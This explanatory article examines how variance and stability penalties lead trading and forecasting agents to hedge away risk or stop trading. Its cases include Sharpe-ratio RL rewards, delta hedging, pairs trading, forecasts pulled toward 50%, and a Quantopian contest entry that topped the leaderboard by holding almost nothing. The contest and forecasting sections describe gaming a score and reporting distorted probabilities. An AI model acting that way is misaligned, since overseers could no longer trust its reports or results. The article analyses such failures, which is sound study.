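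Their paper does not explain how the method handles zero variance, although the printed formula divides by zero at the start of every episode. A single return has no variation, so the first usable ratio comes on the second step at the earliest, and it can be huge. Returns of 1.00% and 1.01%, for example, give a ratio of 201. Later steps take away most of this reward, so the total is still correct without discounting. But if the learning algorithm discounts later rewards by 1% per step, a spike of 201 that disappears on the next step leaves a surplus of about 2, while the example asset's daily Sharpe ratio is only 0.016.

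*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the rewards unchanged and has the agent estimate the statistics needed to calculate the ratio. It defines the ratio as the mean divided by the standard deviation, without specifying a value for zero variance. The calculation works backwards from the end of an episode, where the number of remaining rewards and their variance are both zero, so the ratio is undefined at the end instead of the start. Calculating the variance as B − A² can also lose precision by subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers, and the paper recommends an update that avoids this. The update makes small variances more accurate but does not make it safe to divide by them.

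Both teams tested their methods on portfolios of 11 US stock-sector indices between 2006 and 2021. Nägele and colleagues report an average training ratio of 13.33 for their exact method and 10.51 for the differential Sharpe ratio. The averages in the test years were 0.51 and 0.53, so the exact method's advantage disappeared on new data, which they attribute to overfitting. Tang and colleagues report average test ratios of 1.12 for their own exact method, 0.48 for that of Nägele and colleagues and 0.29 for the differential ratio. The first two results have standard deviations of 0.92 and 0.79 over five random seeds, so the difference between them is only slightly more than one standard error.

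Neither paper's portfolio results include exposure or volatility, so we cannot tell from the Sharpe ratios whether better training led the agents to choose better investments or just steadier ones with lower returns.

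## When does an agent hedge away everything it was meant to do?

A fully hedged agent may trade a lot and still make no more profit than an agent that holds cash. Whether that counts as failure depends on whether its task was to remove risk or to make money.

### The variance-minimising hedge

Suppose an agent holds a position with gain X and sells short h units of another asset, whose gain per unit is Y. The combined gain is X − hY, and its variance is

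Var(X) − 2h Cov(X, Y) + h² Var(Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), measures how far the two gains move together. Setting the slope with respect to h to zero gives the hedge ratio with the lowest variance:

h* = Cov(X, Y) / Var(Y)

At this ratio, the remaining variance is (1 − ρ²) Var(X), where ρ is the correlation between the two gains. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the hedge removes only 56% of the standard deviation (81% of the variance).

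When the hedge is perfectly correlated with the asset, the hedged position has no variance left, and at fair prices it earns nothing before costs. If each trade costs 0.1%, an agent that buys $1 million of a fund and hedges all of it spends $2,000 on the two trades and ends up with the same exposure as an agent that does nothing.

An agent that can hold cash should therefore prefer cash to a full hedge. The full hedge becomes the best response when the agent can't hold only cash, for example because it has a minimum position size or an existing position that it cannot sell.

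A partial hedge can make sense even without such a rule. Suppose a portfolio of stocks moves one-for-one with the market, which has a mean gain of 5% and a standard deviation of 20%, like the example asset. Under a variance penalty, the best amount of the market to sell short is

h = 1 − μ/(2λσ²)

The hedged fraction is 0.375 at λ = 1 and 0.9375 at λ = 10, which leaves market exposures of 0.625 and 0.0625. These equal the best positions in the example asset at those weights, because hedging is another way to choose market exposure.

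A full hedge removes the market's contribution to returns and leaves whatever the choice of stocks adds. If stock choice adds 2% a year with a standard deviation of 5%, hedging raises the Sharpe ratio from 0.34 to 0.40. If it adds nothing on average, hedging leaves only noise and trading costs.

### When hedging is the task

A call option gives its owner the right to buy an asset at a set price by a set date. The option's delta is how much its value changes when the asset's price changes by one dollar, so over a short interval delta is approximately the variance-minimising hedge ratio. In delta hedging, traders who own the option sell delta units of the asset short and adjust that position as delta changes.

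In the Black–Scholes model, the standard theory of option prices, a trader who adjusts the hedge continuously and pays no costs earns exactly zero. This is a success if the trader's job is to remove the risk of options bought from clients. Doing nothing would leave all of that risk, so a penalty on variability encourages the agent to trade in this case.

In *Option Hedging with Risk Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Vittori, Trapletti and Restelli (2020) used an algorithm that penalised reward volatility to train agents to hedge a 60-day option on a simulated asset, with five adjustments a day. Without trading costs, the agents learned to reproduce the delta hedge. The asset had no upward drift, so hedging sacrificed no expected profit, and even a small penalty produced a full hedge.

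With trading costs, delta hedging cost 0.286 on average, about 9% of the option's initial price of 3.24. The trained agents did better by trading less. Their results relative to the delta hedge were:

| Risk-aversion weight λ | Change in average profit | Change in standard deviation of profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.20 | +0.17 |
| 2 | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| 5 | +0.08 | −0.01 |
| 10 | +0.05 | −0.01 |

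When delta jumped, the agents held their positions in case it fell back, and adjusted them only if the gap between position and delta became too large. With a higher λ, they tolerated only smaller gaps, and at about λ = 20 they were close to the ordinary delta hedge. At λ = 2, the agent beat the delta hedge in 81% of the test scenarios.

When Vittori and colleagues quadrupled trading costs, those costs became the main source of variation in the delta hedge's profit, so an agent could make its results steadier by trading less. They add that with very high costs, the best policy may be not to hedge at all.

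They also tried a different reward, e^(−λ × profit). At high λ the rewards grew too large and training crashed, while at very low λ the reward was almost constant and the agent learned nothing. For example, at λ = 1,000 a loss of 1 gives e^1000, which is too large for standard computer arithmetic. At λ = 0.0001, a profit of 1 gives 0.9999 and a loss of 1 gives 1.0001.

These failures were numerical and did not affect the main method, which trained well across a wide range of λ. The printed formula also rewards losses more than profits, so it is probably missing a minus sign. Using (1 − e^(−λ × profit))/λ instead would correct the sign and solve the problem at low λ, because this expression approaches plain profit as λ shrinks.

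The main method had a different difficulty with portfolios of options that expired on different dates. In early attempts, Vittori and colleagues found it extremely hard to teach an agent to stop hedging an option after it expired. An agent that keeps the hedge is then betting on the asset's price, because the hedge no longer offsets the option.

### Forced hedges and free agents

In pairs trading, the hedge is only a means of making a profit. A trader finds two stocks whose prices usually move together, waits until the gap between them is unusually wide, then buys the relatively cheap stock and sells the relatively expensive one short. Movements of the whole market largely cancel out, and the trader gains if the gap narrows.

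*Enhancing Financial Algorithms for Pairs Trading using Reinforcement Learning* (Petre-Luca, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compares agents that could choose only the size and direction of a hedged pair with agents that could choose their position in each stock separately. Both kinds trained on simulated prices and received the log return as their reward, with no variance penalty. The comparison therefore tests the effect of forcing an agent to hedge, but not whether a stability-weighted reward would make it choose to.

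The agents then traded on real prices from 2020 to 2023, with a 0.1% fee on changes in position. The comparison was a fixed rule that traded only when the gap was unusually wide. Uninvested money earned 5% a year.

| | Visa/Mastercard: annual return | Visa/Mastercard: money in positions | McDonald's/Yum: annual return | McDonald's/Yum: money in positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced hedge | 3% | 83% | 2% | 84% |
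| Free agent | 10% | 29% | 6% | 13% |
| Fixed rule | 5% | 43% | 7% | 29% |
| Cash only | 5% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The hedged agents used more than four-fifths of their money and earned less than cash. Part of the reason is that a short sale needs collateral, so both sides of a hedge tie up capital. On Visa and Mastercard, the hedged agent gave up about 4 percentage points of interest a year, while its trades earned only about 2 points after roughly 2.3 points of fees.

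Petre-Luca attributes the weak results to timing. The hedged agent usually bet in the right direction, but it kept trading when there was no good opportunity. Across eight pairs, its returns tended to be higher where the fixed rule also made more money, so it was still doing some of its task. The free agent held mostly cash when it had to pay fees, but without fees it typically bought both stocks and profited from the rising market.

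Four training runs per setting and two main stock pairs are not much evidence. The thesis also reports two different Sharpe ratios for the hedged agent trading McDonald's and Yum without fees, +0.11 in the text and −0.15 in the table. The negative figure is more plausible because the agent returned 4% when cash paid 5%.

In *AlphaZeroBeta*, Belyakov (2026) reports much better results for a hedged agent. The agent had to buy and sell short equal values of stock. Its reward was its margin over a stock index, divided by the portfolio's volatility, minus penalties for trading and for correlation with the index. Correlation does not depend on position size, so the agent could not avoid that penalty just by shrinking its positions.

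In historical tests on seven stock indices from 2014 to 2024, the agent's average Sharpe ratio was 1.25, and its correlation with each index stayed within 0.15 of zero. A comparison portfolio that only minimised correlation had a negative Sharpe ratio on all seven. We would expect this if removing market risk creates no profit by itself and the agent's gains came from choosing stocks.

But some of the paper's figures look wrong. Belyakov gives a maximum drawdown of 67% for holding the S&P 500, about twice the 34.1% that Duong and Huynh report for a fund tracking the same index from 2020 to 2022. That shorter period includes the index's deepest fall of the decade. The results need an independent check before they count as strong evidence that hedged agents make money.

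### Forecasting 50%

A forecaster can hedge with a single number. Suppose a program reports a probability q that an event will happen and receives the quadratic score, also known as the Brier score. Written so that higher is better, it is

score = 1 − (q − x)²

Here x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A report of 50% scores 0.75 either way, so the score has zero variance, but the user can't learn from the report which outcome is more likely.

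If the true probability is p, the mean and variance of the score are

mean = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²
variance = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)²

The mean is highest at q = p, so without a variance penalty the program should report what it believes. With the penalty, the best report is

q = [p + 2λp(1 − p)] / [1 + 4λp(1 − p)]

Subtracting one half from both sides makes the effect clearer:

q − ½ = (p − ½) / [1 + 4λp(1 − p)]

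The report's distance from 50% acts like exposure. It shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero unless p is 50%. Even a tiny λ distorts the report, because a small move from p toward 50% barely lowers the mean score but immediately reduces the variance.

| True probability | Best report at λ = 1 | Best report at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 51% |
| 70% | 61% | 52% |
| 90% | 79% | 59% |
| 99% | 97% | 85% |

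A user who knows λ can calculate the true probability from an exact report. At λ = 10, a 60% chance is hard to tell from a 70% one if the user doesn't know λ or sees only rounded reports.

How much the agent hedges also depends on whether the designer penalises the variance of each score or of an average. The average of 100 independent scores has a hundredth of the variance of one score. With λ = 10 applied to the variance of that average, the best report for an event with a 90% chance is about 89%.

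### Risk-averse forecasters

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) defines hedging as reporting something other than one's true belief to improve the expected score. Proper rules prevent this, but they don't guarantee honest reporting when the forecaster also dislikes variation.

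*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success. Under a quadratic rule scaled to 100, an honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. A report of 50% pays 75 in either case, so a sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers to report 50%.

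With a variance penalty and the original 0-to-1 scale, reporting 50% scores better than reporting honestly when λ exceeds 1/[4p(1 − p)], or about 1.33 for this analyst. At that threshold, the best report is halfway between the two, at 62.5%. An agent that can report any probability will therefore move its forecast gradually toward 50% as λ rises, while one limited to an honest answer or "don't know" will switch abruptly at the threshold.

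Researchers studied this problem long before the current interest in AI agents. Winkler and Murphy showed in 1970 that, for some utility functions, risk-averse forecasters report close to equal probabilities under the quadratic scoring rule, according to *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*. Kadane and Winkler returned to the rule in 1988. In 2009, Offerman and colleagues extended the analysis to people who do not maximise expected utility and developed ways to correct the distorted reports.

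Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012) prove the general result for two outcomes in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*. They assume a forecaster who maximises expected utility and values each extra dollar less than the last. For a broad class of proper rules, the forecaster's best report lies between 50% and the true belief, and moves towards 50% as risk aversion increases. Their model differs from a variance penalty, but both distort the report in the same direction.

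With three or more outcomes, the distortion can do worse than make a decision-maker too cautious. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that a firm that takes its forecaster's reports at face value may approve a project when the forecaster is more pessimistic and reject it when the forecaster is more optimistic.

One remedy is to adjust the payment for the forecaster's risk aversion, but the designer has to know how risk-averse the forecaster is. Liu and Saona also look for rules that keep forecasters honest at every level of risk aversion, assuming exponential utility. With two outcomes, such a rule can either pay only for naming the more likely outcome or pay amounts that don't depend on the report, apart from special cases at reports of 0% and 100%. The designer therefore learns at most which outcome the forecaster thinks more likely, because the forecaster has no reason to distinguish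 60% from 90%.

A lottery avoids that loss. The program receives 1 point with a probability equal to its quadratic score, and otherwise nothing. If its overall chance of winning is P, its penalised score is P − λP(1 − P). For every λ, this is highest when P is as large as possible, which happens when the program reports p. The lottery makes the reward noisier, so training may need more examples. At a high λ, training could also get stuck at a bad report, as it can in other tasks with all-or-nothing rewards.

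### Fund managers who copy their index

Human fund managers can face a similar incentive. Clients often judge them by tracking error, the standard deviation of the difference between the fund's return and an index's. A manager who copies the index has almost no tracking error, so the null action here is to hold the index. The fund can then rise and fall with the market while its manager makes no real investment choices.

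Cremers and Petajisto (2009), in *How Active Is Your Fund Manager?*, measured this with active share, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between a fund's portfolio weights and the index's weights. For a fund that only buys stocks, it runs from 0% for an exact copy of the index to 100% for a portfolio with no overlap. They found that, among funds not declared as index funds, those with the lowest active share did worse than their benchmarks after expenses.

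A low active share can also make a modest fee expensive. Suppose a fund charges 1% a year and has an active share of 20%, while an index fund charges 0.1%. The client could buy the overlapping 80% through the index fund for 0.08% of the total investment. The remaining 0.92% pays for the 20% that the manager invests differently, which is an effective fee of 4.6% a year on that portion.

But copying an index is often what the client wants. Declared index funds do it at low cost, and an active manager with no opinion about a company has good reason to hold it at its index weight. Index-hugging is degenerate when clients pay for stock selection and the manager mostly avoids it to keep tracking error low.

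## How did a near-zero return top a trading contest's leaderboard?

A trading contest with known scoring rules can reward investing almost nothing, even more directly than tracking error does. In late 2017, the top entry in one such contest was earning about three millionths of its capital a year. The organiser ranked entries on seven measures, and shrinking every position improved three of them and worsened only one.

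The company Quantopian ran the contest. Its website let anyone write trading programs and test them on past prices, and its hedge fund licensed some of these programs and shared the profits with their authors. Contest entries traded simulated money at current market prices, usually for six months, and the winners received cash.

### A score made of seven ranks

Quantopian ranked the entries on annual return, volatility, Sharpe ratio, Sortino ratio, maximum drawdown, beta and stability. The best beta was the one closest to zero. Stability measured how closely an account's growth followed a straight line, on a scale from 0 to 1.

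The ranks and scores that participants posted in *Monthly contest 38 is over* fit a simple formula exactly, where N is the number of entries:

score = 100 × (N − average rank) / (N − 1)

Each measure therefore gives 100 points for first place and none for last, and the score is the plain average of the seven.

If an entrant cuts every position by the same proportion, volatility, maximum drawdown and beta all improve, and any positive return shrinks. The Sharpe and Sortino ratios stay the same, and stability hardly changes. An entry in the middle on every measure scores 50. If its positions are cut until it ranks first on volatility, drawdown and beta, its score rises to 64, even if it falls to last place on return.

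Participants noticed this before 2017. In 2015, in *Optimizing an algo to maximize contest score*, Rhodes counted five measures that depended on volatility and only three that depended on return. He asked whether he should run his program at a tenth or even a hundredth of its normal size. His count overstates the advantage of smaller positions, because it includes ratios and stability, which barely change when all positions shrink by the same proportion. But another entrant confirmed that smaller positions raised the score, as long as the return stayed above the yield on ten-year US government bonds. At the time, Quantopian subtracted this yield when it calculated the Sharpe ratio.

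A commenter in *Quantopian Contest Criteria & High Risk, High Reward Algos* (2017) correctly noted that low leverage hurt returns but helped volatility, drawdown and beta, "3 factors for 1". Leverage here means the total value of all positions, long and short, divided by the account's capital. When someone in the same discussion complained that the contest punished volatile programs, Quantopian replied that it wanted steady ones because it was building a product for institutional investors. It did not claim that this was the only good way to invest.

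### The leading entry

James Villa, a contest participant, posted the leader's record in *Mystery at Contest 34/35...Case of Flawed Scoring System*. The leader's score was 86.50, which under the formula implies a field of about 417 entries. The points in this table follow from that number:

| Measure | Leader's result | Rank | Points | Effect of smaller positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual return | 0.0003249% | 300 | 28 | Worse |
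| Volatility | 0.00009459% | 1 | 100 | Better |
| Maximum drawdown | 0.00003036% | 1 | 100 | Better |
| Beta | 0.00001323 | 1 | 100 | Better |
| Sharpe ratio | 3.486 | 31 | 93 | None |
| Sortino ratio | 5.843 | 48 | 89 | None |
| Stability | 0.8895 | 18 | 96 | Almost none |

Another entrant described trading a $10 million account. With that much money, the leader would have made about $32 a year. The account would have been as volatile as one with $47 in an asset with 20% volatility and the rest in cash.

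The leader also needed good ratios, which it could not get by shrinking its positions. If it had finished in the middle on both ratios and on stability, it would have scored about 68. Its trading results were steady for their size, but with amounts this small, that could easily have been luck.

An entry with good ratios and large positions did much worse. *Curious to know the formula Q uses to evaluate contest algorithms* describes an entry that had an annual return of 118.9% and a Sharpe ratio of 4.099 but came 113th with a score of 64.95. It ranked 532nd on volatility, 524th on drawdown and 419th on beta, out of the 625 entries implied by the formula. Cutting every position until the entry ranked first on those three measures would have raised its score to about 84.5, even with the worst return in the contest.

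Most of what we know about the near-zero entry comes from Villa. He reported that it led for a couple of weeks and then disappeared from the leaderboard. He guessed that the program was scalping, or making many quick trades for tiny profits, but he had not seen its code. A program that held a share or two and kept the rest in cash could have produced similar figures.

Villa inferred that Quantopian had disqualified the entry, and described a post by staff member Dan Dunn as indirect confirmation. This happened between mid-December 2017 and mid-January 2018, judging by the order of posts in Quantopian's *A New Contest is Coming*. The company had removed leading entries before. Quantopian's *The Process of Naming The September Prize Winner* describes how it disqualified two under a rule that winners had to be "financially prudent". It is unclear whether it used the same rule here.

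The flaw in the scoring is better documented than the disqualification. When Villa complained about the leader's return, Quantopian's staff agreed that the problem was real and said the next contest would fix it. Villa also reported that several similar entries remained in the top 50 after the leader had gone.

### Would subtracting interest have exposed it?

Villa blamed the Sharpe and Sortino ratios, because Quantopian no longer subtracted a risk-free rate from returns. The leader's figures support him on this point. Its return divided by its volatility is 3.43, close to the reported Sharpe ratio of 3.486. With the prevailing rate of about 1.05%, the ratio becomes

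(0.0003249 − 1.05) / 0.00009459 ≈ −11,100

The leader would then probably have come last on both the Sharpe and Sortino ratios, and its score would have fallen from 86.5 to about 61. It would almost certainly have lost first place.

The subtraction would have had this effect only because the simulated account paid no interest. We can tell because the leader held almost only cash and still earned almost nothing. If the account had earned 1.05% on its cash, subtracting 1.05% would have brought the Sharpe ratio back to about 3.43.

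Quantopian wanted long-short strategies, in which a trader buys some stocks and sells others short. The money from the short sales roughly pays for the purchases, so the trader can keep the fund's own capital in Treasury bills as collateral. One participant argued that the trading profit is already a return above the risk-free rate, so subtracting the rate would count it twice. Another objected that borrowing shares costs money and that a leveraged fund has to pay for its borrowing.

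Villa replied that investors compare market-neutral funds with Treasury bills, and a participant in the discussion of Quantopian's contest tutorial quoted Morningstar, a fund research company, making the same point. But a real fund's return includes the interest on its collateral, while the simulated returns did not. A consistent contest would either credit interest and then subtract it, or do neither and charge the cost of borrowing shares and money, but neither method would have exposed the leader.

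Villa's proposal is still defensible as a rule against gaming, since subtracting interest that an account never receives favours large positions. But it would also have lowered the scores of honest long-short programs. For a program with a 3% return and 3% volatility, the ratio would have fallen from 1 to 0.65.

In 2015, subtracting a risk-free rate may not have been enough to keep programs with near-zero returns from ranking high. Rhodes congratulated an entrant whose program placed fifth, though it had returned only 0.05% a year in its backtest, a simulation on past prices. If its contest return was similar, its Sharpe ratio was negative.

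Quantopian's staff also mistakenly wrote in this argument that subtracting a constant from every entry's return would not change the ranking in the new contest, which divides returns by volatility. That is true only if all entries have the same volatility. Suppose one program returns 3% with 2% volatility and another returns 8% with 6% volatility. The first ranks higher, with a ratio of 1.5 against 1.33. After subtracting 1.05% from both returns, the ratios are 0.98 and 1.16, so the second ranks higher.

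### A leverage rule with the old score

Quantopian's first change was a minimum-leverage rule. *Contest 38 rules changes* required entries to have more than 70% of their capital invested at the end of each day. The company described this as a step towards its new rules, designed for long-short programs that held each stock for at least two or three days. Contest 38 kept the old composite score.

The new rule excluded programs that held almost nothing but cash, but a program could still lower its volatility by hedging. An entry with a return of 0.17% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.10 placed fifth in Contest 38. It had the smallest drawdown of all 73 entries and the fifth-lowest volatility, 1.85%. Since most of its capital was in stocks, its long and short positions must have largely offset each other. The entries in seventh and eighth place lost money. An entry that returned 43.9%, with the best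 Sharpe and Sortino ratios in the contest, tied for fifteenth because of its volatility, drawdown and beta.

Only 28 of the 73 entries made money, so a return of 0.17% was good enough for 26th place on that measure.

### The 2018 rules

The new contest began scoring entries on 16 February 2018. It replaced the seven ranks with a score that did not depend on the other entries:

score for each day = day's return / max(annualised volatility, 2%)

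The contest calculated volatility over the previous 63 trading days, and an entry's total was the sum of its daily scores. An early version of the published code mistakenly used the volatility of the whole backtest.

Entries also had to meet several conditions. These are the ones that bear most directly on inactivity, with the reasons that Quantopian's staff gave:

| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| Leverage between 0.8x and 1.1x | Keep programs invested and make entries comparable |
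| Average daily turnover of at least 5% | Collect a larger sample of trades |
| Average daily turnover of at most 65% | Limit the effect of trading costs |
| Volatility floor of 2% | Prevent gaming |

Quantopian gave a statistical reason for the minimum turnover, although it looks like a rule against idleness. Each trade is evidence about whether a program's predictions work, so a program that trades infrequently takes longer to evaluate. The staff chose the 2% floor after looking at past entries and thought it would cover the most extreme cases.

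An entry also needed a positive total return, a condition carried over from the old contest. This would not have excluded the near-zero leader, which made a profit. The total included a two-year backtest, so a program could lose money during the contest and still qualify.

Other rules limited how an entry could invest. No stock could exceed 5% of the portfolio, beta had to stay between −0.3 and 0.3, and long and short positions could differ by no more than 10% of capital. The rules also limited exposure to any one industry or common investment style. Quantopian allowed small breaches on up to 2% of trading days.

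Under the new score, the old leader would have earned about 0.00016 points a year. It would also have failed the leverage rule. The next table compares it with two winners of the old contest and the entry that came 113th. The yearly scores are estimates that assume steady volatility, and they ignore the other conditions:

| Entry | Return | Volatility | Old score | Sharpe ratio | New score per year |
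|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest 36 winner | 3.911% | 0.4173% | 90.80 | 9.271 | 1.9 |
| Contest 35 winner | 5.077% | 1.850% | 90.43 | 2.709 | 2.5 |
| Near-zero leader | 0.0003249% | 0.00009459% | 86.50 | 3.486 | 0.00016 |
| 113th place | 118.9% | 19.72% | 64.95 | 4.099 | 4.1 |

The entry that came 113th has the highest new score of the four, but it might not have been eligible, since its beta of 0.25 was close to the limit. The floor hardly changes the Contest 35 winner's score but cuts the Contest 36 winner's by about four-fifths.

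The conditions excluded some genuine strategies. Programs that closed all their positions before the end of each day failed the leverage rule, however much they traded. Programs that traded on quarterly company accounts could fail the turnover rule. One entrant's program rebalanced weekly, mainly on company fundamentals, and its turnover fell as low as 2.06%. A staff member suggested adding another component to its trading signal, and the entrant agreed to test whether a technical indicator would raise turnover. High enough turnover would have satisfied the rule whether or not the indicator predicted anything.

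### Strategies below the floor

The volatility floor also changed what people entered. Villa, who had complained about the near-zero leader, became one of the floor's critics. His program traded about 800 stocks, and this diversification kept its volatility below 2%. As he explained in *Tearsheet*, he entered a version with about 400 stocks instead, which raised the volatility above 2% but lowered the Sharpe ratio.

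Other entrants reported similar choices in *Simulating High Leverage Execution of Q low volatility market neutral strategy*. One had entered a more concentrated version of his program and found that it was scoring better than the diversified one. Another said that the floor effectively encouraged him to concentrate, and Villa said that he was withholding a low-volatility version. These are only a few people's accounts, but the incentive they describe follows from the formula. Below 2%, reducing volatility further does not raise the score, so an entrant has no reason to accept even a slightly lower return to do it.

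Their main objection was that Quantopian's fund would borrow money to enlarge steady strategies anyway. Participants believed that it used leverage of somewhere between three and eight times. Villa tested one of his programs on data from 2016 at normal size and at five times leverage:

| | Normal size | Five times leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Annual return | 2.9% | 13.2% |
| Volatility | 1.6% | 6.9% |
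| Maximum drawdown | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.80 | 1.84 |

The program's volatility was far above the floor at five times leverage, but at normal size the floor lowered its score from roughly 1.8 to 1.45.

Villa could not reach the contest's 2% volatility floor through leverage alone. He needed about 1.25x leverage to raise volatility from 1.6% to 2%, and the limit was 1.1x. The obvious remaining option was to concentrate the portfolio. The incentive to give up diversification therefore came from the floor and the leverage limit together, and a higher limit would have removed much of it.

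The objection is convincing for a program like Villa's but not for the old leader, because the fund would have had to multiply that entry's positions by about 21,000 to reach 2% volatility. Even a floor of 0.4%, which corresponds to 2% after five times leverage, would have kept the old leader's score below 0.001 a year, and Villa's program would have lost nothing.

Very steady programs deserve some discount because small errors in simulated costs affect their Sharpe ratios more. If real trading costs one percentage point more per year than the simulation assumes, the Sharpe ratio of Villa's program falls from 1.8 to about 1.2. For a program with a 9% return and 5% volatility, the same error lowers the ratio from 1.8 to 1.6. Leverage does not help, because it multiplies the extra cost along with the profit. The Contest 36 winner's ratio of 9.271 came from volatility of only 0.4173%, and a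 fund would want to check that ratio carefully before borrowing money to trade on it.

One entrant proposed removing the floor once a program had traded in the contest for 63 days. By then the volatility calculation would no longer include backtest results, so a backtest designed to have unusually low volatility would not help anyone. But the near-zero leader's low volatility came from its trading during the contest, not from a backtest. Without the floor, Quantopian would have had to rely on the leverage rule and the other conditions to keep out similar entries, and Contest 38 had already shown that an invested program could hedge away most of its risk.

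An author who withheld an entry could still be chosen for the fund. Dunn said Quantopian chose programs for the fund independently of their contest results, so the immediate loss was a chance at prize money. Still, Quantopian's *How to get an allocation in 2019* called the contest the company's best resource for finding authors to fund. By then the fund was combining signals from many programs into one portfolio, which lowered the requirements for each program. Quantopian left the contest rules unchanged for the time being, partly because changing them would create work for its engineers and entrants. It later stopped funding individual programs and, as Quantopian's *Retiring the contest* explains, closed the contest.

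## Is a trained trading agent that stops trading failing, or is it right?

A leverage rule like Quantopian's can detect that a program is idle, but not whether another policy would have done better. An agent that stops trading is right if no other policy would earn it more reward, and otherwise it has failed. Even an agent that is right in this sense may be useless to its designer, because the reward may have made idleness the best choice.

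Idleness can be the best choice for three reasons. The stability term may outweigh a real profit, trading costs may exceed what the agent gains from its predictions, or nothing the agent observes may help it predict prices. Suppose an agent's trades gain 0.05% on average before fees. A fee of 0.1% per trade would be enough to make idleness the best choice. With a fee of 0.01%, only a stability term could do so, and the inactivity would then be degenerate. Training can also leave an agent idle when none of these reasons applies, because it never found the profitable trades.

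### Market makers that rarely trade

A market maker offers to buy a stock at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. It earns the difference, called the spread, when other traders accept both offers. Between the two trades it holds an inventory, which loses money if the price moves the wrong way. Designers often penalise inventory to make the results steadier, and an agent can avoid that penalty by never trading.

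In *JaxMARL-HFT*, Mohl, Li and colleagues (2025) trained market makers on a year of order data for Amazon stock, about 400 million orders. Each episode lasted 64 steps, and each step replayed 100 historical orders. In the main version, the market maker had eight options at each step. One was not to trade, and the other seven were to place buy and sell offers at set distances from the best market prices. A second agent, which had to buy or sell 600 shares, learned in the same market at the same time.

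The market makers learned to trade very rarely, and a penalty on the square of their inventory made them trade even less. None made a net profit, and they lost about 0.2 ticks on average, where a tick is the smallest price change the exchange allows. An agent that never traded would have lost nothing, so the trained agents were still trading slightly too much. Mohl and colleagues note that never trading seems to be optimal under this family of rewards.

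The inventory penalty improved the agents' portfolio value, as we would expect if their trades lost money on average. Agents did markedly worse with an alternative set of actions that forced them to place orders at every step. The two sets also differed in which orders they allowed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of forcing, but it gives no sign that the idle agents were missing an easy profit.

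The simulator may be part of the problem. When several orders have the same price, an exchange fills the earliest first, but the simulator cancels the agent's earlier orders at each step, so the agent keeps losing its place in the queue. Mohl and colleagues suggest that this makes profitable market making difficult. A real market maker could leave its orders in place, so even if the agents were right to stop trading in this simulator, market making in Amazon stock could still be profitable.

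The learning algorithm could teach an agent to trade when trading increased its reward. The second agent faced a penalty for leaving its order unfinished and quickly learned to avoid the penalty. It also beat a standard method that spreads an order evenly over time, by up to 0.2 ticks on average.

The stability term's share of the market makers' idleness is harder to determine. Agents traded little even without the quadratic penalty, but one of the study's two rewards itself discourages holding inventory. It removes some or all of the gains from price movements on stock the agent holds, but counts the losses in full. If the price is equally likely to rise or fall by one tick, and the reward removes all the gains, holding one share has an expected reward of −0.5 ticks even though the expected profit is zero. The other reward ignores inventory and counts only how far each trade was from the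 midpoint of the market prices. Trading frequencies under that reward, without the quadratic penalty, would be a cleaner test.

Another drawback Mohl and colleagues name is that the rewards are not divided by the volume traded. Dividing by volume would stop an agent from improving its score just by trading less, because a loss of 0.2 ticks per share would count the same for ten shares as for a thousand. But it would also bring back the weaknesses of the Sharpe ratio, including an undefined score for an agent that never trades.

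### Agents that stop without a penalty

In a much simpler simulation, the agent that stopped trading was the one without penalties. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making*, Nand and Guney (2026) trained two market makers for 400 episodes of up to 200 steps. One was trained only to make a profit, while the other was also penalized for holding too much stock or too little cash. The profit-only agent earned a reward of exactly zero for long periods. Nand and Guney think it had learned to set its buying and selling prices so far apart that nobody traded with it.

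The penalised agent offered a narrower spread and earned consistently higher rewards in the same market. Both agents were scored on realised profit, excluding the penalties, so the idle agent could apparently have earned more by trading. Its idleness was therefore probably a failure to learn, not the best response to its objective.

This evidence is suggestive at most. Nand and Guney infer the inactivity from rewards and spreads, and do not report the number of trades or training runs. Realised profit also excludes losses on stock the agent still holds, which could make an agent that trades more look better than it is.

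It is also unclear why the penalties helped. They apply only when cash falls below one threshold or inventory rises above another, so an idle agent within both limits incurs no penalty. If the agents started outside the limits, however, the agent trained with penalties would have incurred one at every step until it traded its way back within them. The paper does not give the starting amounts of cash and inventory.

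Rewards can also be too noisy for an agent to learn from. *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for photovoltaic in continuous intraday trading* (2025) describes a solar power producer that sells its expected output a day ahead and can trade during the day to correct the forecast. A price applies to the imbalance, which is any remaining difference between the energy sold and the energy produced. The usual reward includes the value of the imbalance that would have arisen without any trading, which the agent cannot affect. When imbalance prices were high, this amount dominated the reward, and the agents drifted towards inactivity.

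Suppose a good trade adds 1 point to an episode's reward, while the part of the reward outside the agent's control has a standard deviation of 100 points. The agent would need about 40,000 episodes to estimate its average reward to within 1 point (two standard errors). Long before then, a run of bad luck could lead it to estimate that trading lowers its reward.

The paper's remedy is to subtract the reward that a policy of no trading would have earned in the same episode. This removes the part of the reward that the agent can't control. The subtracted amount is the same whatever the agent does, so it cannot change which policy is best. If an idle agent starts trading profitably after this change, its earlier idleness came from a problem in training.

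### A trader that could not cover its fees

The clearest case of an agent going idle without a stability term in its reward comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Trading, from Scratch*, by the practitioner and blogger quantjourney, who built a small program that could bet on a rising price, bet on a falling price or hold no position. The program observed only its current position and how far the price was from its recent average. Its reward was the return on its position minus a fee for each change of position.

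The author trained ten copies of the agent, with different random seeds, on about five months of 15-minute bitcoin prices and tested them on the following seven weeks, ending 22 July 2026. The trading fee was 0.02%. Nine made no trades in the test period. The tenth made 680 trades and lost 5.7%.

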